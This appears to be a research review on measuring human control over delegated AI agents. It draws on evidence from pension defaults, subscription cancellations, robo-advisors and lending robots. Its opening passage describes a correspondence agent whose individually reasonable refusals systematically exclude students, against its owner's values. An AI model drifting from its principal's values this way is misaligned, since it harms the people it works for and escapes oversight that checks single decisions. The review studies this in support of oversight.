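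Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the tracking condition to AI agents and identify a kind of failure that reviewing single actions can miss. They imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, it declines mostly students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The leader cares deeply about mentoring and would object to the pattern, but might not override any single decision. The same could happen if a shopping agent always chose the cheapest supplier and gradually stopped buying from the local shops its owner wanted to support.

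Baum and colleagues propose that the owner write down purposes, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask for help, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. They see this as a complement to stopping the agent while it works. An owner who wrote and revised instructions well might veto almost nothing, and she would control the agent mostly through the changes in its behavior that followed her revisions.

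### Whether anyone can measure this kind of control

A sceptic might object that this makes control unmeasurable, because nobody can observe what an agent would have done if its owner had wanted something else. A company could then claim that its customers were in control whatever the records showed.

But people often test how things would behave in conditions that have not yet arisen. A building manager can test a silent smoke alarm by holding smoke under it. Similarly, a researcher could ask some owners to change an instruction and record whether the agent's next purchases change, or could plant known errors and count how many the owners catch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system's responsiveness must be demonstrable, and accept that people may have to choose how much responsiveness is enough.

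*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets the European Union's rules on human oversight. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but may approve oversight that doesn't work. An experiment can show whether people detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but it is expensive, and its results may not apply to other settings or later versions of the software.

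Some purchases are also neither clearly wanted nor clearly unwanted. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that a person's reasons do not always favour one option over the rest. An owner who values both comfort and a short walk to the station may have no settled preference between two hotels, so there may be no fact about whether the agent booked the wrong one. Suppose owners clearly reject 10 of 1,000 purchases and are undecided about another 30. If they stopped eight of the 10 and none of the 30, the catch rate is 80% if the undecided purchases are excluded and 20% if they are counted as unwanted. A researcher could publish both figures, or count a purchase as unwanted only if the owner would give up something to undo it.

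Small samples add further uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty arose because the study used to check the test included only 32 people without HIV. An override rate corrected using a few dozen carefully reviewed purchases would be similarly uncertain.

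So the objection rules out measuring control by counting overrides alone, but it does not show that control is unmeasurable. It also partly applies to the tests, because a test covers only the changes its designers thought of. For example, an agent that passes a test by adapting to a new budget may still fail to adapt to a divorce.

### Five questions that divide the readings

The model and the philosophical account together suggest five questions on which the two readings disagree.

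1. **Are untouched mandates wanted?** This concerns *e*. Owners who would choose the same arrangement again after looking at it afresh are probably content. If many would leave, their earlier inaction was inertia.
2. **Do owners react when performance falls?** The benign reading requires the catch rate to hold up as errors become more common, or when the owner's own needs change.
3. **Do overrides correct mistakes?** If owners mostly block good decisions, a high value of *f* is inflating the override rate, and more intervention would leave them worse off.
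4. **Can owners reach the controls?** When a platform hides or removes a setting, *p* falls because acting takes more effort, and owners may stop intervening even though they are paying attention and dislike what they see.
5. **Does a stop come in time?** An owner can notice every error and have an excellent kill switch, yet still lose the money if the software spends it before the command takes effect.

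## Are untouched mandates wanted? Evidence from retirement defaults and subscriptions

When an owner leaves a mandate untouched, the record rarely shows whether they would choose it again. Economists have come closest to answering this kind of question by studying workplace pensions, where similar workers have faced different defaults, and monthly subscriptions, where customers must decide whether to continue when their payment card is replaced.

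### Standing orders on a worker's pay

Under automatic enrolment, an employer deducts a share of a worker's pay and puts it in a retirement account unless the worker opts out. Automatic escalation raises that share on a set date each year, typically by one percentage point of pay, up to a ceiling. Payroll software repeats the deduction every payday, so the arrangement resembles a spending mandate, except that the worker never granted it. Workers revoke the mandate if they opt out of the plan, but override only one decision if they decline a scheduled increase, because the old deduction continues.

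In the United States the account is usually a 401(k). Many employers add money of their own, called a match. A typical match might be a dollar for each dollar the worker contributes, up to 6% of pay.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees automatically in its retirement plan at 3% of pay. Among people hired in the year after the change, 86% took part in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up themselves and had had longer to do it.

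Only 14% of the new employees stayed out, but this doesn't show that the other 86% wanted to save. If the two groups had similar tastes, about 49% would have joined under either rule and 14% would have stayed out under either rule. The remaining 37% would be in the plan only because the company enrolled people who did nothing. On that assumption, the default accounts for about 43% of the participants (37 out of 86), and their staying in the plan is almost no evidence of what they wanted. Many of the new employees also kept both the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

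Some of the 37% probably meant to sign up but would never have got round to it, so the default gave them what they wanted. To find out whether the rest were happy with it too, we need to know what such people do later.

### Opting out in Britain and Ireland

Since 2012, British law has required employers to enrol workers in a workplace pension if they earn more than £10,000 a year and are aged between 22 and the state pension age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tracks two rates, defined in its *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* (2025). The opt-out rate is the share of newly enrolled workers who leave during an initial window. The rate of "stopping saving" is the share of all active members who actively decide to stop, which makes it a revocation hazard.

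About 11–12% of new savers opted out of workplace pensions in the latest year, according to the official figures for 2025 reported in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. A year earlier, 8–10% opted out, and under 1% of active savers stopped saving each quarter (DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees*, 2025). Even if exactly 1% stopped each quarter, only 3.9% would stop over a year. The opt-out and stopping rates have both risen since then but remain low, according to DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026).

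DWP tries to count only real decisions to stop contributing. When it uses tax records, it treats a worker as having stopped only if she is still in the same job, still earns enough to qualify, and makes no contributions in the following four months. Anyone measuring revocations of spending mandates would need a similar rule, because many mandates will end when an owner closes a bank account or moves to another service.

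British workers also have a good reason to stay enrolled. Under the minimum terms, a worker puts in 4% of her qualifying earnings, her employer adds 3% and tax relief adds 1%, so each £4 of her own money brings another £4. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, point out that opt-outs did not rise significantly as the government increased the minimum total contribution from 2% to 5% and then to 8%. Workers were paying more, but the employer's share also rose from 1% to 3%, so they had more to lose by leaving. Inattention may therefore not be the only reason they stayed.

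Ireland started its own scheme on 1 January 2026. More than 29,000 of the 800,000 workers enrolled since then, or less than 4%, left during the first two-month opt-out window, according to The Irish Times' *More than 29,000 workers opt out of auto-enrolment pension during two-month window* (2026). The Irish rate may be lower than the British one partly because Irish workers have to stay for six months before they can opt out, and those who joined late may not have reached the window yet.

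A worker who is glad to be in a pension may still be saving the wrong amount. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies report *Automatic enrolment*, participation among eligible private-sector employees in Britain rose from just over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024. But the report also cites a government commission's estimate that 15 million working-age people are saving too little for retirement. A low opt-out rate is therefore better evidence that people accept the pension than that they have chosen its terms.

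### Separating overrides from job changes and withdrawals

Choi and colleagues mainly study nine American firms that adopted automatic policies between 2003 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrolment alone, two added automatic escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both together. Each firm applied its new policy only to people hired after a certain date, so Choi and colleagues could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

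Most earlier studies measured the contributions of workers who were still at the firm. Choi and colleagues measured how much a worker had saved by the time she left. They converted that sum into the constant share of pay she would have had to save to reach it, assuming a 5% annual return. For example, suppose a worker contributes 3% of her pay for two years, leaves before she is entitled to keep any of the employer's match, and takes 42% of the balance in cash (the average across the firms). She has kept 58% of what she saved, so her rate on this measure is 1.74%.

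By this standard, enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, escalation by 0.2%, and the two together by 0.8%. Choi and colleagues put the gain from escalation at 0.3% in an August 2024 version, then lowered it in the December revision. The study was still a working paper in July 2026, according to EconPapers' *Details about James Jinwoo Choi*.

These gains are much smaller than one would expect from the first year of contributions. The table shows how Choi and colleagues' estimate changes as they account for more of what happened. All figures are percentages of income.

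| What the estimate takes into account | Enrolment alone | Escalation added | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer money lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

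Overrides explain most of the fall in the estimate where firms added escalation, but little of it where they introduced enrolment alone. With escalation, workers who did not take the first increase account for 1.00 of the 1.59-point fall. With enrolment alone, more than half of the fall comes from cash withdrawals, nearly all of them made after people had left their jobs.

A worker who leaves for a better job has not rejected her pension, but withdrawals are harder to classify. If a departing worker had less than $1,000 in her account, the employer could close it and send her a cheque without her consent, and almost all of the money from these accounts left the retirement system. About half of the money left when balances were between $1,000 and $5,000. A worker who cashes out $4,000 has in a sense undone the saving, but the mandate had already ended with the job. She may have needed the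 money while she looked for work, so counting her withdrawal as an override could mistake hardship for a judgement about the deduction.

### Why most workers did not escalate

At the five firms with escalation, 40% of the employees still there on the first scheduled date took the increase. In a larger group of 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43% did so on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

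Across the 21 firms, 54% of workers saving less than the ceiling escalated on the first date, so about 46% of those who could override the increase did so, which is still very high for a default. The 57% figure for all workers is higher because it includes people who had already chosen to save at or above the ceiling and had no increase to decline. At one firm, only 17% of all employees escalated, compared with 43% of those below its 6% ceiling.

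Acceptance rates differ in other records. An early study by Shlomo Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Richard Thaler reported that about 85% of workers accepted escalation, but it mostly counted opt-outs made before the first increase was due, so it missed workers who opted out at the last moment. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 63% accepted. Choi and colleagues suggest that workers in their own sample may have found the dates of the increases more noticeable.

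The software's rules also affect the count. Two other plan administrators, Voya and Empower, stop escalation for anyone who actively changes their contribution rate. A worker there who raises her own rate from 4% to 7% would appear to have rejected automatic increases, although she wanted to save more. In a Vanguard plan, her previous choice about escalation would already be selected on the screen. An analyst comparing the companies could easily mistake this difference in design for a difference in what workers want.

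Contributions grew about as fast among earlier employees without escalation as among employees with it, so Choi and colleagues conclude that most of those who accepted the increases would have saved more anyway. This is fairly good evidence that they were content with the increases. It also fits the finding that, at the firms with enrolment alone, about half of the workers still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

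Nine firms is a small sample, and the gain from enrolment alone ranged from 0.08% of income at one firm, where people already tended to save without a default, to 1.37% at another.

### Why a small cost can keep people in place

If workers are this willing to adjust their saving, it is puzzling that so many leave the default alone at first. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds that a cost of about $250 to change one's contribution can explain this. Earlier estimates of that cost ran to thousands of dollars.

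Workers who delay signing up for a pension can often make up later for what they missed, as Choukhmane noted in a 2019 draft. Earlier reasoning was roughly that if a worker gave up a year of her employer's match, worth $1,500, by not signing up, then signing up must have felt at least as bad as losing $1,500. This assumes that the money is gone for good.

Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she contributes, up to 6% of her pay. She is willing to save $2,400 over two years. If she contributes $1,200 each year, the employer adds $600 each year. If she contributes nothing in the first year and $2,400 in the second, the employer adds $1,200. The total match is the same, so by waiting she loses only a year's return on the $1,800 that she and her employer would have contributed in the first year, or $90 at 5%.

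An effort cost of $250 can be enough to make the employee wait, because waiting costs her only $90 and may spare her the effort altogether if she changes jobs. In the Vanguard plans, 29% of new employees left within a year. An economist who looked only at the $600 of match lost in the first year would infer an effort cost of more than $600.

To estimate the figure, Choukhmane compared people hired in the year before and the year after 34 American plans introduced automatic enrolment. He then built a model in which workers save, borrow, lose jobs and find new ones, and looked for the cost at which simulated workers kept the default as often as real ones did. Among the real workers, the median worker who had to sign up had caught up after three years, having contributed as much in total as the median worker enrolled automatically.

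British data support the same conclusion. Choukhmane followed workers who moved to employers that did not yet enrol people automatically. Those whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new pension than colleagues whose previous employer had not. Some may have felt they had already saved enough, but staying in a pension by default did not give them a lasting habit of choosing one.

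Workers also respond when the default suits them less. Participation fell at 86 other American firms that raised an existing default contribution, as one would expect if opting out takes a fixed amount of effort, because a worse default gives more people a reason to make that effort. The fall counts against the idea that workers simply treat the default as advice about how much to save.

Choukhmane's $250 includes the time needed to fill in a form and also the effort of paying attention and working out a better choice, which the Danish mortgage study tried to separate from hassle. If owners of spending mandates behave similarly, the case for benign delegation is weaker, because it relied on owners cancelling over a loss of a dollar or so. With a real threshold of $250, an owner could lose $20 a month to the software for a year without cancelling. The estimated cost is the same dollar amount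 for everyone, so it takes a larger share of a low earner's income.

### When a new payment card forces a decision

Subscriptions offer a more direct test, because card replacements occasionally interrupt them for reasons unrelated to the service. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each company that charges it. If she does nothing, the subscription ends. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these replacements to find out how many people would keep paying if they had to choose.

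They obtained records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021 and picked ten popular monthly services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. They selected customers whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, and who kept using the account throughout a 25-month period. After dropping the first month, when many people are on a trial, they had 635,021 subscriptions.

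The share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by about 8 points a month for two months around a card replacement. The actual drop was more sudden, but it appears spread over two months because the records do not show exactly when each new card arrived. All ten services lost more subscribers than usual when cards were replaced, with losses ranging from only slightly above normal at one service to more than 30% of subscribers at another.

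Some customers might have moved the subscription to a different card, so Einav and colleagues checked whether people used the account less after their card was replaced. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, so most customers seem to have kept using the same account and let the subscription lapse.

Strulov-Shlain's commentary on the study, *Discussion*, goes further and describes many, or even most, subscribers as people who would not subscribe again if their subscriptions were suddenly cancelled. The average figures support "many" better than "most". The typical subscription in the sample lasted 17.6 of the 25 months, so roughly 70% of customers were paying at any given time. A fall of 16 percentage points over two months is therefore a little under a quarter of those paying, and about three-quarters entered a new card number.

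### How much of the jump was unwanted?

Some of the customers who left may have thought the service was worth its price. A replaced card reverses the default, so the inertia that kept people subscribed now makes them leave. Suppose a service costs $10 a month and cancelling or renewing feels like a $3 nuisance. A customer who values the service at $8 keeps it while the card works, because cancelling would save her only $2. A customer who values it at $12 also keeps it. When their cards are replaced, both let it lapse, though only the first was paying more than the service was worth to her.

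Einav and colleagues built a model for each possibility. In the first, customers cancel once the service is worth less to them than its price, but only in months when they think about it. A replaced card makes everyone think about it, so the jump in cancellations consists of people who would already have left if they had been paying attention. In the second, customers pay attention every month but find it a nuisance to change anything, as in the example above.

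Under the first model, a subscriber has an 18% chance, on average, of thinking about a service in a given month. After a service stops being worth its price, the chance that she has still not reconsidered it six months later is about 30% (0.82⁶). For the service with the least attentive subscribers, the monthly chance is 4.5%, so about 58% of unwilling subscribers would still be paying after a year (0.955¹²).

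Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raises a seller's revenue by 87% on average, compared with what it would earn if everyone canceled promptly. At a service with that average increase, about 47% of revenue (87 of every 187 dollars) comes from months that an attentive customer would not have paid for. Across the ten services, this share ranges from about 12% to more than two-thirds. In the second model, the increase in revenue is 120%.

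The data cannot show which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more than hassle, partly because of the studies of drug plans and mortgages that separated the two. The inattention model also fits the data slightly better for half of the services and about equally well for the other half. In a consumer survey they cite, nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

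Customers may also foresee some of this. In a newspaper experiment by Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain, people were less likely to sign up when the subscription would renew automatically. The revenue estimates take the original subscribers as given, so if automatic renewal puts some customers off, the estimates overstate what sellers gain.

### From pensions and subscriptions to AI agents

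A pension deduction is a known percentage of pay that a worker can check on her payslip. An AI agent may buy dozens of different things at changing prices, so its owner can be happy with the mandate but unhappy with a third of the purchases. Even in pensions, many workers who accepted enrollment declined automatic contribution increases, which suggests a similar problem. An owner's decision to keep an agent is likewise weak evidence that she approves of any particular type of purchase.

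The owner of an agent has also normally opted in, unlike workers whose employer enrols them without their asking, so she must have wanted the mandate when she granted it. But subscribers opted in too, and presumably thought the service was worth its price at the time, yet within 18 months many would not type in a card number to keep it. An owner's initial permission is therefore poor evidence of what she wants a year later.

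Pension defaults usually serve the saver, because employer contributions and tax relief make up for much of what workers lose by not paying attention. The economist Alicia Munnell takes Choi and colleagues to believe that automatic policies help and do little harm, even though the benefit is smaller than they first thought (Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*). However, Choi and colleagues also cite an estimate that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrolment creates, which suggests that some workers would rather have had the cash. In Choukhmane's model, workers are better off signing up for themselves than being enrolled automatically, unless we think they should be more patient than they are.

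Agents resemble subscriptions more than retirement defaults in who profits from inaction. An employer that matches contributions saves money when a worker opts out, so it has little reason to hide the opt-out. A subscription seller may earn nearly twice as much from customers who forget to cancel. A company that charges a monthly fee for a shopping agent, or takes a commission on each sale, is in much the same position as the subscription seller.

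Waiting also loses more money with an agent. Choukhmane's modest cost can explain so much inaction because a worker can save more next year and recover most of what she missed. An owner whose agent overpays for printer ink cannot recover the money by shopping more carefully later. If she does nothing while large losses accumulate, $250 of effort doesn't fully explain her inaction, and she probably hasn't noticed the losses.

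An owner may, however, notice a wrong purchase sooner than a subscriber notices an unwanted subscription. People forget a streaming service because they have stopped watching it, but when an agent orders the wrong shoes, a parcel arrives at the door. So the subscription figures are likely to overstate how often owners miss a wrong delivery. They are a better guide to purchases that aren't physically delivered, such as software licences. A mandate that expires unless renewed would test whether the owner still wants it, just as a replaced card tests whether a subscriber still wants a service.

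## How often investors override robo-advisors and automatic rebalancing

People with a pension deduction or a subscription mainly decide whether to continue it. Robo-advisor clients can also watch their results rise and fall every day, which gives them regular reasons to step in. Their behaviour helps show whether people respond to how well software performs or mostly to luck.

### How rebalancing works, and what a client can change

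A new client fills in a questionnaire about her goals, age, how long she plans to invest and how much risk she can bear. The algorithm turns her answers into a target mix of assets, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. As prices change, the portfolio drifts away from the target, and the software trades to bring it back.

Suppose a client invests $10,000, with $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds. Shares then rise by about 29% while bonds stay flat. Her shares are now worth $7,765 of a total of $11,765, or 66%, so a crash would cost her more than she had planned for. To return to 60%, the software sells $706 of shares and buys bonds with the money. After a crash, it sells bonds to buy shares, at a time when many people would least like to own more of them.

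*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) describes how Vanguard's robo-advising service works. An algorithm assigns each client to one of five glide paths, which set the mix of assets based on the client's risk tolerance and how soon they need the money. A human advisor explains the plan and may adjust it within fixed limits. Once the client accepts, the algorithm checks the portfolio every quarter and trades automatically if it has moved far from the target.

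A client of a robo-advisor may be able to intervene in four ways, although few services offer them all.

| What the client changes | What happens | Type of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Her risk score or goal | The software aims for a different mix | Changing a goal |
| A single trade | The software skips or reverses it | Veto |
| The share of her wealth she delegates | The software manages less money | Cap |
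| Her membership | The software stops trading for her | Revocation |

After sign-up, Vanguard trades without the client's input, so a client who dislikes the trades mostly has to leave. Other services let clients approve each rebalancing or switch the robo-advisor on and off, so their override rates measure something different from departures at Vanguard.

### How often Vanguard's clients left

*Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) followed about 55,000 clients of the Vanguard service from January 2014 to March 2018. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service. Greig worked at Vanguard, which supplied the data.

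The study relies on Vanguard having matched clients with human advisors almost at random. Vanguard gave each new client whichever advisor was free for a first call, and it tried to balance workloads without considering how good an advisor was at keeping clients. The clients of different advisors had similar wealth, investments and past returns, although their average ages differed by about a year.

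Greig and colleagues rated each advisor by the share of their *other* clients who stayed, so that a client's own departure could not affect her advisor's rating. They split the advisors at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisors were still using the service, compared with 86.8% of clients with low-retention advisors. The table shows the share of clients who quit in a month.

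| | After a month when the share market rose | After a month when it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low-retention advisor | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| High-retention advisor | 0.28% | 0.30% |

These revocation rates are low, close to the rate at which British workers stop saving in their pensions. In calm months, a high-retention advisor reduced quitting by about 23%. After any month in which the American share market fell, quitting rose by 37% among clients with low-retention advisors and hardly at all among the others. The period studied did not include a crash on the scale of 2020.

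The advisors had almost no influence on the portfolios, so the same software made the same kinds of trades for both groups of clients. After a bad month, about 21 more clients in every 10,000 left if they happened to have a low-retention advisor. The revocation hazard therefore partly measures how well the company's staff reassure people. Greig and colleagues accept that advisors may do this through either good information or salesmanship, and quit rates don't show which. This matters for human control because a persuasive advisor could also talk a client out of leaving a service that was bad for her.

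### Why new clients react more strongly

Greig and colleagues explain the reaction to falls as learning. A client doesn't know how good the algorithm is, so she revises her opinion as results arrive:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (latest result − old estimate)

The weight *w* that a client gives to one month's result equals *τ*ᵧ / (*τ*₀ + *τ*ᵧ), where *τ*₀ is how sure she was beforehand and *τ*ᵧ is how informative the result is. If she starts out as sure as someone who has seen nine months of results, she gives the next month a weight of 1/10, and after three more years she gives a new month only 1/46. On this account, a good advisor makes the client surer at the start. Greig and colleagues estimate that high-retention advisors made clients about 90% less sensitive to falls.

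Long-standing clients reacted less, as the model predicts. Among clients with low-retention advisors, the monthly quit rate after a fall rose from 0.30% to 0.52% for newer clients and from 0.42% to 0.46% for longer-standing ones. The latter increase is too small to distinguish from chance. However, the more nervous clients may have left early, so the calm of those who remained is not necessarily due to learning.

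These falls are also poor evidence about the algorithm. In the model, the client learns by comparing the service with what she could earn elsewhere, but a fall in the whole share market would have hurt most of the alternatives too. According to Rossi and Utkus, clients had an average of 54% of their money in shares before they joined and 59% afterwards. If shares drop by 10% and nothing else changes, the average client loses 5.9% with the service and would have lost 5.4% with her old allocation, so she learns very little about the algorithm from the loss.

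### When clients must approve each trade

In August 2017, a large French asset manager introduced a robo-advisor for workplace savings plans that leaves the final decision to the saver. If a portfolio strays too far from its target, the robo-advisor emails the saver, who must log in and accept the proposed trades before they are made. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied these plans using Amundi's records from January 2016 to June 2021. Brière works for Amundi.

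Savers received an alert in 8.6% of the months after they subscribed, or about once a year. They rebalanced after about 44% of alerts. When savers rebalanced, with or without an alert, they followed the robot's proposal about 85% of the time. If that rate also holds after alerts, savers followed the proposal after about 37% of alerts, made a different change after about 7%, and did not rebalance after the other 56%.

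The 56% who did not respond may include savers who never opened the email, so the figure is not a reliable measure of disagreement. If the robo-advisor had traded automatically, as Vanguard's does, their silence would have counted as acceptance, and the override rate would have looked very low. The 7% who chose a different change are better evidence of disagreement, though some silent savers probably disagreed as well.

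*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) isolates the effect of this design choice in an experiment. From May to July 2022, 742 people in Britain each managed a hypothetical portfolio for ten weeks, starting with £50. The researchers later paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group invested without help, a second received a robot's advice each week but had to make the trades themselves, and in a third the robot made the trades unless the participant overruled it.

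Much of the apparent rejection of the robots' advice was a failure to act on it. Both robots gave the same kind of advice, based on a test of each participant's risk preference, but participants who had to make the trades themselves improved their portfolios in only 40% of weeks, against about 90% when the robot traded automatically and 19% without a robot. By the last week, 25% of those who received only advice had moved everything into the safe asset, which lost 10% a week, compared with fewer than 1% of those with the automatic robot.

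In the French plans, at least, failing to act on an alert usually cost little. Bianchi and Brière calculated what savers would have earned if they had followed every alert at once, and put the average cost of keeping control at between 0.025% and 0.054% a year, or roughly €9 to €19 on an average plan of about €35,000. Few people would think that worth much effort. But the cost varied widely. The worst-affected 5% of savers each lost at least 2.9% a year by not following the robot's alerts, while some others gained by ignoring them.

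Savers rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts in the bear markets of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, compared with 48% at other times. They may have been reluctant to buy shares in a crash, or they may have avoided their accounts altogether. Bianchi and Brière's login records end in November 2018, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right for 2020.

### Trading in default funds

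Most American workplace savers have a simpler form of automatic rebalancing, the target-date fund. It holds shares and bonds, keeps the mix close to a target, and gradually moves towards bonds as the saver's retirement approaches. Many savers never chose their fund. According to PLANADVISER's *Vanguard DC Plan Designs Drive 25-Year Record Outcomes*, 98% of the Vanguard plans with automatic enrolment put new members in a target-date fund.

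PLANADVISER reports that only 1% of savers who held nothing but a target-date fund changed their investments in 2025. Among all Vanguard participants, 5% traded that year, matching the record low of 2024, according to 401(k) Specialist's *‘How America Saves 2026’ Preview*. By contrast, 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 95% Club* (2026) reports that 20% of savers without an advisor traded in 2004.

Part of this long decline came from a change in what people own. At the end of 2025, 69% of Vanguard participants had their whole account in a target-date fund, a balanced fund or a managed account, up from 9% in 2005, according to InvestmentNews' *Auto-enrollment, retirement plan adoption rates hit new highs in 2025, says Vanguard*. But other savers also seem to trade less. Vanguard (2025) reports that 11% of savers with neither an advisor nor a pure target-date holding traded in 2024, compared with 20% of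 all unadvised savers twenty years earlier.

The 1% figure may understate how often savers override the default. A saver who moves half her account from a target-date fund into a share fund no longer has a pure target-date holding. If Vanguard classifies people by what they own at the end of the year, it will count some of those who overrode the default in the other group. Even without this problem, a low rate would not be surprising, because the fund already does the rebalancing that other savers have to do themselves.

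Investors who don't trade may still be paying attention. In Vanguard's *How America Saves 2026* (2026), 67% of those who used the mobile app in 2025 opened their account more than once a month, compared with 22% of website users. These figures leave out people who never looked. Rossi and Utkus found a similar pattern among robo-advised clients, who, after signing up, logged in more often for a quick look at their wealth but spent less time on investment decisions. An investor can follow her balance closely without checking what the software is doing.

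### What investors did when markets fell

As the pandemic spread and share prices fell sharply between 19 February and 20 March 2020, 8% of Vanguard's retail and workplace clients made a trade, according to BenefitsPRO's *Vanguard trading activity up, but most staying the course* (2020). Among households with only a workplace plan, 2.5% traded, according to VISTA Today's *Vanguard Investors Remain Disciplined Despite Market Volatility* (2020). Half of the households that traded did so only once, and about seven in ten moved money into shares.

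Workplace savers reacted even less in April 2025, when new American tariffs shook the markets. Vanguard found that 2.7% of unadvised savers had traded between 1 January and 11 April, compared with 2.5% in the same period of 2024. The company's self-directed brokerage clients, who choose their own investments, were much more active. Up to 9% of them traded between 3 and 9 April alone, according to figures in Kiplinger's *Don't Veer Off Course at the First Sign of a Squall*.

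Some of the trading in April 2025 was probably costly. Alight (2025), a retirement plan administrator, recorded that savers moved out of shares as prices fell early in the month and bought back in as the market recovered. However, savers traded an average of only 0.024% of balances each day, even in what was the busiest month since October 2020.

A more recent market fall lasted from 27 January to 30 March, apparently in 2026. According to Vanguard's *Investor behavior*, 17% of investors traded during it, twice as many as in the recovery from 31 March to 15 April. But the fall lasted 63 days and the recovery only 16, so the daily pace of trading may well have been higher in the recovery. Sellers had a median age of 56, against 40 for buyers and 48 for people who did not trade. Older savers have less time to recover from a loss, so some may have sold because they realized during the fall that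 they were taking too much risk. Savers also made more trades in April 2026, but the average share of retirement money in stocks rose only from 72.8% to 73.9%, according to BenefitsPRO's *Discipline holds as 401(k) savers navigate April's market rebound* (2026).

All these figures describe workplace savers and brokerage clients, so they are indirect evidence about robo-advisors. They suggest that a market fall alone rarely leads people to abandon a default fund. Keeping the fund helps savers who would otherwise sell at the bottom, but it is weak evidence of whether savers would notice if the fund itself got worse.

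### How lenders adjusted a robot month by month

Peer-to-peer lending gives owners more reason to react, because some loans go bad and the owner can see which. In *Human–Robot Interaction* (2021), Ge, Zheng and colleagues studied 4,374 people who lent money through a large Chinese website between January 2015 and June 2016. In April 2015 the site introduced a free robo-advisor that estimated each borrower's risk of default and bid on loans that suited the lender's risk tolerance. Lenders could switch it on or off at any time, and 63% used it at least once.

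Ge and colleagues measured the robot's share of each lender's bids every month, not how often lenders switched the robot on or off. For an average lender, this share had a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The standard deviation would be 49 points for a lender who used the robot for every bid in 42% of months and for none in the rest. Many lenders therefore probably alternated between using the robot for nearly all their bids and for almost none.

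Lenders used the robot slightly less after a month in which more of its loans defaulted. Ge and colleagues estimate that doubling these defaults reduced the robot's share of bids by about one percentage point, while doubling defaults among loans that lenders had picked themselves raised it by nearly two points. The previous month's returns and defaults from two months before had no detectable effect.

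Lenders were responding to the number of defaults, which is a poor measure of results. A lender with 200 loans and four defaults is doing much better than one with 20 loans and two defaults, yet has twice as many defaults. Lenders ignored the return, which takes the size of the portfolio into account. The website's monthly report listed the return and the number of defaults but not the share of loans that had defaulted, which may have encouraged the mistake. A default could also come from a loan made many months earlier, which would make it weak evidence of how well the robot was choosing now.

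Frequent adjustment was associated with lower returns. Ge and colleagues compared the fifth of lenders whose use of the robot varied most with the fifth whose use varied least, matching them on loan types and lender characteristics. Among the 134 lenders they could match, those whose use varied most earned about 4.2% on completed loans, compared with 4.9% for the other group. Whether lenders mostly increased or mostly reduced the robot's share made no clear difference.

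Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to leave the bidding to the algorithm, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against frequent changes. In the same analysis, lenders who gave the robot a larger share of their bids also tended to earn less. The results support sticking to one's own judgement about as well as they support leaving the robot alone. Lenders who keep changing their minds may also differ from steady lenders in ways that matching did not capture, such as financial knowledge.

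### Overrides after pure bad luck

With real investments, it is hard to prove that an owner reacted to noise, because a loss might contain some information about the software. Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem. Each week, the computer drew one of three equally likely outcomes, in one of which every risky asset lost money. The draws were independent, so participants could learn nothing from a bad week about the next week or the quality of the robot.

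Participants nevertheless departed further from the automatic robot's allocation after a bad draw. Lambrecht and colleagues measured the distance by squaring the difference in each asset's share and adding the squares. A bad draw raised this sum by 0.05, a large increase compared with the average of about 0.09 among participants who were active that week. Participants who only received advice showed no clear reaction. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that people may regret delegating a decision that turned out badly, but they could not measure regret directly.

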